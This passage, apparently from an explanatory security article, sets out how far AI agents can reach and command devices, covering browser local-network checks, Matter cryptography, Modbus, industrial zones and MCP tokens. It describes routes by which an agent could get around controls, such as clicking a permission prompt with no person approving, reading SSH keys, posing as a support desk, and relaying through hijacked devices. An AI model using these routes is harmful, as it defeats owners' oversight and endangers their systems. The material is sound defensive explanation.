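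3. If the target is less public than the page, the request needs permission. A page from the internet that contacts the lamp falls under this rule. A page on the lamp that loads a picture from the internet doesn't.
4. The page must be a *secure context*, which for an ordinary website means that it arrived over HTTPS. Otherwise the request fails without any prompt.
5. If the user has not decided about this site before, a prompt appears. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives Chrome's wording: "Look for and connect to any device on your local network."
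6. If the user agrees, the browser sends the request to the lamp. If not, the request fails.

The second step defeats ordinary DNS rebinding. The browser checks the address behind each new connection, so any domain that starts pointing to 192.168.1.1 triggers the prompt.

The HTTPS rule created a problem because browsers usually stop a secure page from loading anything over plain HTTP, and most household devices have no certificate and so support only HTTP. Chrome therefore allows these requests when it can recognise them in advance as local and the user has given permission.

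A permission can also outlast the situation in which the user gave it. WICG describes how a site allowed to contact devices on one network could keep contacting devices on another after the user takes the laptop there. Someone who clicks "Allow" at home to set up a printer could thus expose devices at the office.

### What the browser check leaves open

Local Network Access applies to web pages, so it has no effect on an agent that runs curl. It only partly restricts an agent that operates a browser. Thompson confirmed to another developer that opening a router's settings page directly needs no permission, so an agent can type the lamp's address into the address bar and click on whatever controls appear. An agent that controls the whole screen could also click "Allow" on the permission prompt without any person approving the access.

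IPv6 leaves a less obvious gap because the browser classifies devices by address, so it treats a lamp in the living room as public if the lamp has a public IPv6 address. WICG acknowledges the problem for organisations whose internal networks use such addresses and lets administrators reclassify them as local, but a household is unlikely to do that. Chrome also does not yet check requests from one local device's page to another local device, so a malicious page on a hacked camera could use a visitor's browser to contact the lamp. On Android, apps that display web pages through the built-in WebView component bypass Chrome's prompt, and only Android's own permission can restrict them.

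The first version of the check covered ordinary web requests but not every way a page can open a connection. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list WebSockets and WebTransport, two ways of keeping a connection open for messages in both directions, as additions in Chrome 147, released in April 2026. Chrome Platform Status describes a later extension of the check to Background Fetch, which handles long downloads. The status of WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in the browser, is less clear, because MDN lists it among the restricted types but Google's notes for version 147 don't mention it. The check has also had ordinary bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) records one, fixed in version 147, that let a specially made page get around it.

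Among other browsers, Firefox is the furthest along. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026), the restrictions apply by default for all users from version 153, released on July 21, 2026. Microsoft's Edge, which is built on the same code as Chrome, was expected to get the prompt in version 143, according to Topedia's *Chromium 141 is coming, SharePoint admins should act before October 2025* (2025). Safari was still behind in the summer of 2026. Gower's *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (2026), an entry in the bug tracker for Safari's engine, describes code for the check but notes that no prompt exists yet.

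How well the prompt works also depends on how often people see it for no good reason. van Ieperen visited 45,000 popular websites with an automated browser and found many requests to local addresses. Most came from bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes, or sites trying to reach their own app on the visitor's computer. Someone who keeps seeing the prompt on shopping sites may start clicking "Allow" out of habit, which would also let in the rare page that targets the router.

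### Factories and power stations

Operators of industrial plants tend to assume that an intruder will eventually get into the office network, so they put further barriers behind it. A common design arranges the plant in layers, with sensors, valves and motors at the bottom, then the controllers that run them, then the control room, and the office network at the top. A buffer zone with a firewall on each side separates the office from the control room, and no connection should run straight through it. An engineer who works remotely logs in to a *jump server* in the buffer zone and starts a second session from there. If an agent on an office laptop sends a packet to a pump controller, the first firewall drops the packet and the agent's connection times out.

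Attackers usually get past the firewalls between office and control networks by using legitimate remote access. In December 2015, attackers who had entered the office networks of Ukrainian power distributors stole employees' login details and used them to reach the control systems over a VPN. They then opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The firewall could not distinguish the attackers from staff because the company allowed that kind of connection. Attackers can also get in through temporary firewall rules that nobody removed, or through a maintenance firm's mobile modem, which bypasses the network's protective layers altogether.

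A *one-way gateway*, or data diode, uses hardware instead of rules to keep traffic moving in one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Opening a TCP connection takes packets in both directions, so software at the plant's end collects the readings and sends them without waiting for an answer, and software at the office end provides a copy. The agent on the office laptop can then read the pump's pressure but cannot change it, however capable the model is. Plants also need software updates and sometimes remote repairs, which require inbound traffic. Operators may therefore add a second gateway in the other direction, or an ordinary connection for emergencies, and an attacker will look for that inbound route.

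The strictest arrangement is an *air gap*, where a network has no connection to any other. This blocks every packet from outside, but people can still carry malware in on USB sticks or contractors' laptops. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, could spread on USB sticks, so it did not need a network connection to get in. Many supposedly isolated networks also turn out to have a forgotten cable or modem that connects them to another network.

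A coding agent whose model runs in a remote data centre cannot work on a truly isolated network, because its requests never reach the model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, does not need an outside connection. If somebody installs one on a computer in the isolated network, it can contact whatever that computer can.

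## Why does a device refuse commands from a stranger?

A well-designed device obeys a command only if the sender can prove its identity and has permission to give that command. *Authentication* verifies who the sender is, and *authorisation* determines what the sender may do. Both checks happen after the packet reaches the device.

The lamp in the running example accepts commands over plain HTTP. Suppose its owner adds a password, which the laptop sends with every command. An attacker who intercepts one of those messages on the Wi-Fi has the password. Encrypting the message would hide the password, but the attacker could record the encrypted message and send it again, and the lamp would carry out the command a second time.

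### Challenge and response

A device can prevent both attacks by requiring a different proof each time. Suppose the lamp and the laptop share a secret key, a random number of 128 bits:

1. The laptop tells the lamp that it wants to send a command.
2. The lamp replies with a *challenge*, a fresh random number.
3. The laptop puts the key, the challenge and the command through a one-way function, a calculation whose result does not reveal what went into it. It sends the result along with the command.
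4. The lamp does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and obeys only if the results match.

The key never crosses the network. An attacker who records a response can't reuse it later, because the lamp will have issued a new challenge that needs a different response. The attacker also can't change "off" to "on" along the way, because the response was calculated partly from the command.

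However, anyone who extracts a shared key from the lamp can pose as the laptop. *Public-key cryptography* avoids this with a pair of keys. The laptop signs the challenge with a private key that it never gives out, and the lamp checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures.

The lamp then needs to check whose public key it has. A *certificate* is a small file that ties a public key to a name and carries the signature of a *certificate authority* (CA). A device that trusts the CA can recognise a phone it has never connected to.

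### How a lamp joins a Matter home

Matter is a smart-home standard from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group that includes Apple, Google and Amazon. Suppose the owner replaces the HTTP lamp with one that uses Matter. The new lamp has no record of its owner, so the first proof is a setup code printed on the lamp or its packaging. In outline, joining works like this:

1. The owner scans the code with a phone. It contains an eight-digit passcode.
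2. The phone and the lamp each combine the passcode with fresh random numbers and exchange the results. They arrive at the same encryption key only if both used the same passcode. An eavesdropper can't test guesses against a recording of this exchange, so every guess takes a new attempt with the lamp, which leaves joining mode after 20 failures.
3. The phone sends a random challenge, and the lamp signs it with a key installed at the factory. This shows that the lamp is a certified product and not a counterfeit.
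4. The lamp generates a new key pair, keeps the private key and sends the phone the public one. The home's own CA, which the phone's app or its maker usually runs, signs a certificate for the lamp.
5. The phone installs that certificate, the public key of the home's CA, and a 128-bit key that all the home's devices share. The lamp also records its first administrator.
6. The phone gives the lamp the Wi-Fi password if it needs one, and the two reconnect using their certificates.

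There are about 100 million possible passcodes, so 20 random guesses have about a one in five million chance of including the right one. Once the lamp has joined a home, its printed code stops working unless an administrator reopens joining mode or somebody resets the lamp. A visitor who can reach the reset button may therefore be able to take over the lamp, though the reset erases its membership of the old home.

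From then on, a phone must open an encrypted session before it can control the lamp. The phone and the lamp each create a one-time key pair and send each other the public half. Each then signs both one-time public keys with its permanent private key and sends the signature with its certificate. The one-time keys serve as the challenges, so a signature from an earlier session is not valid in a new one.

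Both sides then calculate the same session keys and use them to encrypt every message with the AES cipher. Each message also carries a counter, and the lamp discards any message whose counter value it has already accepted. This prevents an attacker from turning the lamp off by recording an "off" message and sending it again.

An agent on the owner's laptop could create a certificate authority (CA) in under a second and issue itself a certificate with the same name as the owner's phone. The lamp would reject the certificate because it was signed by a CA that the lamp doesn't trust. The agent would get at most an error saying that the two sides share no trusted CA.

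### Privileges on the access list

A valid certificate shows only that the sender belongs to the home. What the sender may do depends on an *access-control list* stored on the lamp. Each entry names one or more senders, a privilege level, and optionally the part of the device it covers. The list might look like this:

| Sender | Privilege | What it permits on the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Energy display | View | Reading whether the lamp is on |
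| Wall switch | Operate | The above, and switching or dimming |
| Hub | Manage | The above, and lasting settings such as the lamp's behaviour after a power cut |
| Owner's phone | Administer | The above, and changing the access list itself |

The lamp refuses any request that its access list doesn't permit. If the energy display sends "off", the lamp verifies that the message is genuine and still returns an access error. The list also limits what an attacker gains from a hacked device. Someone who takes over the wall switch can turn the light on and off, but can't add a new administrator.

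These limits depend on how the owner's app fills in the list, and apps commonly make their own hub an administrator. The lamp also accepts commands from anyone who can use the right key, including a thief with the owner's phone.

### SSH keys and zero trust

Servers have long used a simpler version of the same arrangement. SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a server remotely, can be set to accept only the public keys listed in a file for each account. To log in, a client signs data that includes an identifier unique to that connection, and the server checks the signature against the listed keys. If the client has no matching key, the server refuses the login and the user sees "Permission denied (publickey)".

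SSH needs no certificate authority for this, because somebody adds each key to the file by hand. It usually grants broader access than Matter does. A registered key normally lets its holder do everything the account can do, unless the administrator has restricted that key to a particular command.

Neither the Matter lamp nor the SSH server accepts a command just because the sender is on the local network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this a general principle in its 2020 publication SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. Under *zero trust*, a request from inside the network needs the same proof as one from outside, and each grant of access covers one session and only the rights needed for the task. The older approach was to check people at the edge of the network and trust whatever was inside, so an agent on an office laptop would be trusted because the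 laptop was inside the network.

### Guessing keys, PINs and passwords

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^12 guesses a second, trying them all would take 3.4 × 10^26 seconds, or about 10^19 years. A billion machines working at that speed would need about ten billion years, a little less than the age of the universe.

A more intelligent attacker does no better at this. A properly generated key has no pattern to reason about, and a wrong guess gives no hint of whether it was close. Shorter secrets are a different matter:

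| Secret | Possible values | All values at 10^12 guesses a second | All values at 10 guesses an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 6 weeks |
| Matter passcode | about 10^8 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1,100 years |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 2 × 10^11 | 0.2 seconds | 2.4 million years |
| Twelve random letters and digits | 3 × 10^21 | 100 years | 4 × 10^16 years |
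| 128-bit key | 3 × 10^38 | 10^19 years | 4 × 10^33 years |

The last column assumes that the device limits the rate of guessing. A four-digit PIN is secure only with such a limit. If a door lock allows five attempts and then requires its owner to unlock it from an app, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting in. Without a limit, an attacker making one guess a second could try every PIN in under three hours. The limit also doesn't apply if an attacker steals the file in which a service stores scrambled copies of its users' passwords, because the attacker can then test guesses on their own machines.

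The table's figures apply only to random secrets, and people rarely choose at random. When Nick Berry analysed 3.4 million leaked four-digit passwords in 2012, nearly 11% were 1234, and the three most common choices made up over 18%. A sensible guesser would therefore open the lock that allows five attempts far more often than one time in 2,000. Reasoning helps here because a model that has read someone's social media posts can put a pet's name and a birth year near the top of its list of guesses.

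An attacker often doesn't have to guess a password or key, because people reuse passwords that criminals have already published and programmers sometimes leave keys in public code. A capable agent can quickly search for these and try them where they are likely to work. It can also write to the lamp's owner, posing as the manufacturer's support desk, and ask for a login code. Any of these credentials can let the attacker in even when the cryptography works as designed.

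An agent on the owner's laptop may not need to deceive anyone, because SSH private keys usually sit in a folder that any program running under the owner's account can read. If nothing else protects the key, the agent can log in to every server that accepts it. A passphrase on the key file helps, as does a hardware key that signs only when someone touches it.

### The RSA records of 2026

The long search times in the table assume that nobody has found a shortcut around the search. That assumption could fail for public keys, because a public key contains enough information to determine the private one. Only the difficulty of the calculation protects the private key, and in 2026 AI systems made some of those calculations easier.

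RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can reconstruct the private key. McPherrin (2026, *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*) used a desktop computer to factor the 512-bit key of a certificate authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. Back then, anyone with the private key could have issued certificates for any website.

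On September 19, an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor a much larger number, the 896-bit challenge number in Weis's *RSA-896* (2026). It was the second record in 16 days, and the gain came from better engineering of a known method. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing.

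Current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits, and the difficulty of breaking them grows steeply with length. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder than the September record. Since the record took 30 GPU-years, breaking such a key would take about a trillion. This estimate is rough and applies only to the known method, but even if it were a thousand times too high, breaking the key would still be far from feasible.

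Older keys are more vulnerable. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to cut the cost of attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys. A device from the 2000s that still relies on a key of that length to check its software updates is now less protected. The Matter lamp is unaffected because Matter does not use RSA.

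### The weaknesses announced in December

Matter relies on elliptic curves, which allow much shorter keys. The private key is a number, and the public key is the point on a curve that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Computing the public key from the private key is quick. For P-256, the 256-bit curve that Matter uses, the best published methods for recovering the private key from the public key take about 2^128 steps, the same figure as in the table.

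A better method may now exist. On December 2, in *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

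Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. The NSA's advice tells organisations to look for a list of algorithms that includes Ed25519, a signature method common in SSH, and by implication P-256, but not RSA. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) is consistent with this conclusion, as it sets out a plan for Chrome to stop trusting CAs that use P-256 keys from March 15, 2027. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, considers the more mundane explanation that the NSA may have left P-256 off its list simply because any software that supports it also supports something stronger. Garrett thinks P-256 is probably weakened but has no idea by how much. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum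 Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

The most specific figure comes from a rumour, reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), that a new algorithm cuts the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to about 2^85. At 10^12 steps a second, that would take 1.2 million years instead of 10^19, and a million such machines would finish in a little over a year. Cook puts the energy cost at around $100 million per key, with estimates ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. As of December 4, no public paper had given a figure, according to *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026).

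A Matter home's certificates are secure only as long as it is impractical to compute a P-256 private key from its public key. An attacker who computed the private key of the home's CA could issue a certificate in the name of the owner's phone, and the lamp would accept it as an administrator's. The attacker would first need the CA's public key and the 128-bit key that the home's devices share, neither of which Matter sends unencrypted. A hacked bulb in the same home holds both. Today that bulb has only the rights that other devices' access lists give it, which may be none. If breaking P-256 became practical, the bulb could become an administrator of every Matter device in the home.

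An attacker would have no reason to spend $100 million to switch off a lamp, but some keys are worth far more than access to one home, especially the ones manufacturers use to sign firmware. Someone who could forge a manufacturer's signature could produce a false update that every device of that model would accept as genuine. The NSA release singles out firmware signatures because the way a device checks them may be hard or impossible to change after it is sold.

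For most targets, other attacks remain much cheaper than breaking the cryptography. Persuading an owner to hand over a login code costs almost nothing, and Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a laptop's security chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in such a chip may be safer than a stronger key stored as an ordinary file.

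The encryption of messages within a session seems more secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a reduced version of AES. The attack applies to seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, while the full cipher with 128-bit keys uses ten. The same research significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system used.

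Valsorda advises people who run SSH servers to update their software and replace their keys with a type that combines Ed25519 with a post-quantum signature, so that a forger would have to break both. A Matter lamp has no setting that lets its owner do the same. Chrome's deadline doesn't help either, because it covers only public websites' certificates. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that private CAs are exempt even within the browser. Giving the lamp stronger signatures would require a change to the Matter standard and then an update from the manufacturer, which may never come for an older model.

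## What can one device order another to do?

A device can carry out only the requests its software supports, even when the sender passes every identity and permission check. The owner's phone may be the Matter lamp's administrator, but it can't make the lamp record a conversation, because the lamp has no microphone and no recording command.

### The lamp's list of commands

Matter groups related commands into *clusters*, such as On/Off for switching and Level Control for dimming. To send a command, a phone specifies the device, the part of the device (its *endpoint*), the cluster, the command and any arguments. The Matter Handbook's *Interaction Model* compares this to a remote procedure call, in which one computer runs a named part of a program on another.

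The whole standard had 159 clusters in June 2026, according to Project CHIP's *Matter Clusters Implementation Status* (2026), and a lamp needs only a few of them. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023) defines these commands for switching and dimming a lamp:

| Command | Main arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Off, On, Toggle | None | Switches the lamp off, on, or to the opposite state |
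| OffWithEffect | Type of fade | Fades the lamp out |
| OnWithRecallGlobalScene | None | Restores the settings from before the fade |
| OnWithTimedOff | Time to stay on, time to stay off afterwards, whether to act only if already on | Switches the lamp on for a limited time |
| MoveToLevel | Brightness, transition time | Changes to that brightness |
| Move | Up or down, speed | Brightens or dims until the lamp reaches its limit |
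| Step | Up or down, size of step, transition time | Changes the brightness by a fixed amount |
| Stop | None | Halts a change in progress |

The arguments have limits too. The longest time OnWithTimedOff accepts is 65,534 tenths of a second, or about 109 minutes. "Move up" stops at the lamp's own maximum brightness, which no command can exceed.

An agent can also choose a valid command that doesn't have the intended effect. If a lamp is off, MoveToLevel normally leaves it off. To switch the lamp on at half brightness, the agent has to use a separate command, MoveToLevelWithOnOff.

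A request outside the list produces an error. Matter.js, an open-source implementation of the standard, includes these status codes:

| Request to the lamp | Reply |
|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | 195, unsupported cluster |
| Carry out command number 9 in the On/Off cluster, which has no such number | 129, unsupported command |
| Switch on a second light that the lamp doesn't have | 127, unsupported endpoint |
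| Change the brightness, with no brightness given | 133, invalid command |

The lamp's software matches numbers against a list and can't interpret an argument or a plea, so an AI can't persuade it to make an exception.

Manufacturers can shorten the list further. Matter.js' *OnOff.Feature* describes a type of device that must accept Off but must not support On or Toggle, which would suit a heater that nobody should start from another room. Under Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, a controller can send a thermostat a suggestion instead of a command. According to the Matter Handbook, the thermostat can compare the suggestion with the user's preferences and recent manual changes, and it reports a reason if it doesn't follow the suggestion.

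Even a small set of commands can be dangerous. A smart lock may accept only a few, but one of them unlocks the door. An attacker could jam the radio, capture an "unlock" message before it reaches the lock, and deliver it later. To prevent this, Matter lets the sender set a time limit, in milliseconds, before sending the command. The lock rejects the command if it arrives after that limit.

### Sending a command and running code

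Adding a single command to a device requires new software. Matter has no command for erasing all the sensitive data on a device, so Mangar, Chandler and colleagues added one to a simulated microwave oven in *Enabling Research Extensions in Matter via Custom Clusters*. They defined the command, wrote the code that carries it out, attached it to one of the oven's endpoints and rebuilt the firmware. They also had to modify Home Assistant, the hub software that controlled the oven, so that it could send the command. Their method works only on devices whose firmware the researcher can replace, such as development boards.

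A command selects something that the manufacturer has already programmed, but someone who can run their own code on the lamp's chip can add new behavior. The lamp could then search the network for other devices, report that it is off while it is on, or use its stored keys to send messages in its own name. It still couldn't record a conversation, because it has no microphone.

An attacker who can only send messages to a device may still be able to run code on it by exploiting a vulnerability. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Security & Privacy for Security & Privacy Experts* (2021) lists device takeover through a maliciously crafted message among the threats to Matter and rates its severity as high. The countermeasure it gives is to require firmware update support on every device, but an update helps only after somebody has found the flaw and the manufacturer has fixed it.

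### Limits below the command set

Code that runs on a device doesn't automatically control all of it. On a laptop, a program with an ordinary user's rights can read and delete that user's files, but it can't replace parts of the operating system. Phones restrict apps further by running each one in its own sandbox. A hijacked weather app can't open a banking app's files, and it can use the camera only if the user has allowed it to. To get past these limits, an attacker needs a second flaw, this time in the operating system.

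A cheap lamp often has no such divisions. Its chip may run a single program that handles the Wi-Fi, the keys and the light, so a flaw in any part can expose the rest.

*Signed firmware* makes it harder to replace that program. A typical update works like this:

1. The manufacturer calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the new firmware, and signs it with a private key.
2. The lamp downloads the firmware and the signature. It calculates the hash itself and checks the signature with a public key that the factory installed.
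3. The lamp compares the version number with that of its current firmware. It rejects older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw.
4. If everything matches, the lamp installs the update.

Losty and Mandalari's *An Analysis of Matter IoT Security Against International Standards and Regulatory Framework* explains that Matter's own update system includes both the signature and the version check. However, manufacturers may use a different update method. The standard also lets them decide how to protect the keys stored on a device, and it sets no minimum period for providing updates.

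*Secure boot* repeats the signature check every time the device starts. A small, unchangeable program built into the chip checks the next program before starting it, and that program checks the main firmware. If someone has altered the firmware, the device does not run it. This catches changes that bypassed the update system, such as those made by a thief who opens the case and rewrites the memory chip. Many inexpensive chips support secure boot, but the device manufacturer has to turn it on.

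Neither protection removes flaws from genuine firmware. An attacker can send a message that exploits such a flaw and keep the malicious code only in working memory, which secure boot never checks. Restarting the lamp deletes the code, but the attacker can send the same message again.

Hardware can impose limits that no software can change. A hacked smart thermostat could call for heat from a boiler all day, but the boiler has a separate switch that cuts off the burner when the water gets too hot. The switch responds to temperature and accepts no messages. It protects only against overheating, though, so an attacker who turned the heating off in January could still cause the pipes to freeze.

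Some safeguards that look like hardware depend on software. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that a program without administrator rights could reprogram the camera's own chip on certain older Macs, so that the camera could record without turning on its indicator light.

### Translators and small devices

Two devices that use different protocols can't command each other directly, even if both have an on/off switch. Before the Matter standard, the competing smart-home platforms of Apple, Google, Samsung and Amazon relied on software specific to each device, according to Losty and Mandalari. Many older products still need a hub to translate between protocols.

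When the owner's phone sends a Matter "off" command to an old Zigbee bulb through a hub, the hub accepts the message, looks up which bulb it refers to, builds an equivalent Zigbee message and sends it by radio. When the bulb answers, the hub translates the reply. The translation works well because Matter took the idea of clusters from Zigbee, so many commands have close counterparts.

Other translations lose information. An old television may use the same infrared "power" signal to turn on and off. The television sends no reply, so the hub cannot detect whether it is on. If an agent asks the hub to turn it off, the signal may turn it on instead, and the hub may still report success.

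A hub can pass on only the commands that its programmers have translated. It is also a valuable target, because someone who takes it over can usually send any of those commands to every device behind it. The Alliance's 2021 presentation lists infecting a gateway to attack the devices behind it among the attacks that Matter's designers considered.

An AI that took over a lamp couldn't copy a large language model onto it. According to the same presentation, Matter can run on simple chips with less than 128 kilobytes of working memory and less than one megabyte of storage. A fairly small language model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes, which is about 4,000 times that storage and 30,000 times that working memory. Real lamps may have several times more memory than the minimum, but that is still far too little. A hijacked lamp could still run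 a tiny program that relays messages for a model elsewhere, which may be all an attacker needs.

### How much control each method gives

Devices can also command each other without any hub. Espressif's *Matter Clusters, Attributes, Commands* gives the example of a dimmer switch that controls a light through the On/Off and Level Control clusters. The table compares this with other legitimate methods:

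| Method | Credential needed | What the sender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command, such as switch to lamp | A certificate for the home and an entry on the lamp's access list | Use the permitted part of one device's command set |
| Hub | A login or token for the hub | Use the translated commands of every device connected to the hub |
| Manufacturer's cloud | The owner's account password or a token | Operate that manufacturer's devices on the account, and often change their settings |
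| Remote shell, such as SSH | A password or private key for an account on the computer | Run any program that the account may run |
| Remote desktop | A login, or a code from the person at the computer | Do almost anything that person could do with a mouse and keyboard |
| Device-management system | An administrator's account | Install software, change settings, and lock or erase every enrolled device |

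The last three give much broader control than the others. A remote shell lets the sender run any program, though the operating system still limits what an ordinary account can do. A sender with an administrator's account can remove most of those limits, so being able to give the computer commands is almost the same as controlling it.

A device-management system gives this kind of control over many machines at once. Companies use systems such as Microsoft's Intune to manage employees' laptops and phones. Enrolling a laptop gives the management server authority over it. The laptop then contacts the server regularly and carries out its instructions, which may include erasing the laptop. This is useful when an employee loses it.

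In March 2026, attackers used that function against Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. According to the preliminary analysis in ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, they took over administrator accounts, created new ones with the highest level of rights, and used Intune to send erase commands to many devices. Investigators found no malware on the affected systems. The laptops and phones carried out a genuine command from a server they were set up to obey.

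The attackers, a pro-Iranian group called Handala, said they had erased more than 200,000 systems (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*). A source told the security news site BleepingComputer that nearly 80,000 were erased, all within three hours, according to a copy of its article on Fixed Intel. The lower figure is more believable because the attackers had a reason to exaggerate. Some employees had enrolled their own phones and lost personal data.

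Neita's *Stryker Incident Advisory* reports that Stryker's connected medical devices were unaffected. This may be because Intune can erase only devices enrolled in it.

Someone who stole the keys to 80,000 lamps could switch the lamps on and off, but at Stryker, control of one management system was enough to erase a similar number of computers and phones. An AI agent with the same administrator's account could have sent the same commands without finding a flaw in any of the devices. Some management systems can require a second administrator to approve an erase command, so one stolen account is not enough.

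### Modbus and equipment that obeys anyone

Some industrial equipment accepts only a narrow set of commands but does not check who sent them. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many factories still use, lets a controller read and change numbers stored in other machines. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1a* (2004) divides a message into an address, a function code, data and an error check. The error check detects accidental damage to the message but does not identify the sender, and the message has no field for a password or signature.

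Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus* explains how a controller operates a motor drive. To run the motor in reverse, the controller sends function code 05, which changes a single bit, along with the address of the drive's "reverse" bit and the value 1. To change the speed, it sends code 06 with a 16-bit number, a request that is 12 bytes long over a TCP network. A programmer can send this request with one line of code, because the function documented in Raimbault's *modbus_write_register* takes only a connection, an address and a value.

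Modbus in this form therefore does not require authority, one of the four conditions for control. Choosing a suitable command can still be difficult, because the addresses are just numbers. The same address might set the speed on one drive and the acceleration on another, so the sender needs the manual or the plant's own records to tell which. A capable model can read manuals quickly, and researchers have tested AI agents on simulated industrial systems.

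People have already used Modbus to cause harm. In January 2024, attackers cut off the heating to about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. The security company Dragos found that the malware, which it named FrostyGoop, sent Modbus commands to heating controllers. The attackers had also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked some monitoring functions. A version check like Matter's is meant to prevent such downgrades.

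Newer Modbus software can encrypt connections and authenticate the sender. *Modbus (TCP/UDP/Serial)*, a documentation page for the open-source industrial library Apache PLC4X, lists settings for both certificates and shared keys. The machine at the other end has to support them too, and an older one may not, since factories often keep a motor drive for decades.

Where it doesn't, the main protection is to keep outsiders' packets from reaching the equipment, using the network zones and one-way gateways described earlier. Some industrial firewalls also read the function code in each message, so they can let an office computer read a pump's pressure but block codes 05 and 06. But if an attacker takes over a controller that is allowed to send those codes, the firewall lets the attacker's commands through.

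Engineers therefore build protections into the equipment itself. A drive can reject speeds above a set maximum, although an attacker may be able to change that maximum if it is stored at a writable address. An emergency stop wired directly into the motor's power supply doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a mechanical valve that opens when pressure gets too high.

Many dangerous industrial plants also have a separate safety controller, which shuts down the process if a measurement leaves the safe range. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Those controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

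## How do AI assistants that operate devices get their authority?

An AI assistant can usually operate a device because someone has connected the two. The owner logs in to a hub or a manufacturer's account and approves the assistant. The assistant's software then receives a *token*, a string of characters that it sends with later requests in place of the owner's password. An agent that runs commands on the owner's computer may not need this step, because it can use the keys and logins already there.

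### One request through Home Assistant

Suppose the owner of the Matter lamp runs the hub software Home Assistant on a small computer at home and wants to control the lamp from Claude. Home Assistant can act as a server for MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools. The setup steps appear in Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, and the rules for logging in are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The owner makes the connection once:

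1. The owner pastes the web address of Home Assistant's MCP server into Claude's settings. Claude connects from the cloud, even for someone using the desktop app, so Home Assistant must be reachable from the internet.
2. Claude's software contacts that address without a token. The server answers with status 401 and information about where to log in.
3. The owner's browser opens Home Assistant's login page. The owner types the password there, so Claude never receives it.
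4. Home Assistant sends the browser back to Claude with a one-time code, which Claude's software exchanges for a token. The software must also present a secret that matches a value it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

After that, the owner can switch off the lamp with a sentence:

1. The owner types "turn off the living-room lamp", and the model produces a tool request that names the lamp.
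2. Claude asks the owner for permission, unless the owner has chosen to always allow that tool.
3. The harness adds the token and sends the request to Home Assistant. MCP requires the token on every request, and the model itself never needs to see it.
4. Home Assistant checks the token, compares the arguments with the tool's definition, and looks for the lamp among the devices it may offer to assistants.
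5. Home Assistant sends the lamp a Matter "off" command over the local network, using its own certificate.

The lamp's access list contains only the hub. The lamp can't distinguish commands that began with an AI from those that began with a person or a timer, so any limit on what the AI may do has to take effect before the hub sends the command.

### How much the owner hands over

Home Assistant groups its tools into sets. The "Device control" set covers only the devices and sensors that the owner has exposed to voice assistants, and according to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, the owner has to opt in to each one. Only administrators can use another set, also named "Home Assistant", which can read everything in the system, including logs and history, and perform any action.

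Home Assistant's main MCP address gives Claude every set of tools by default, including those from add-ons the owner installs later, and it requires an administrator's login. An owner who exposes only a lamp but connects Claude to the main address would therefore let it operate everything Home Assistant controls, possibly including the front door. A separate address offers only the Device control tools. If the owner also logs in there with an ordinary account, the addresses for the other tool sets will reject the resulting token.

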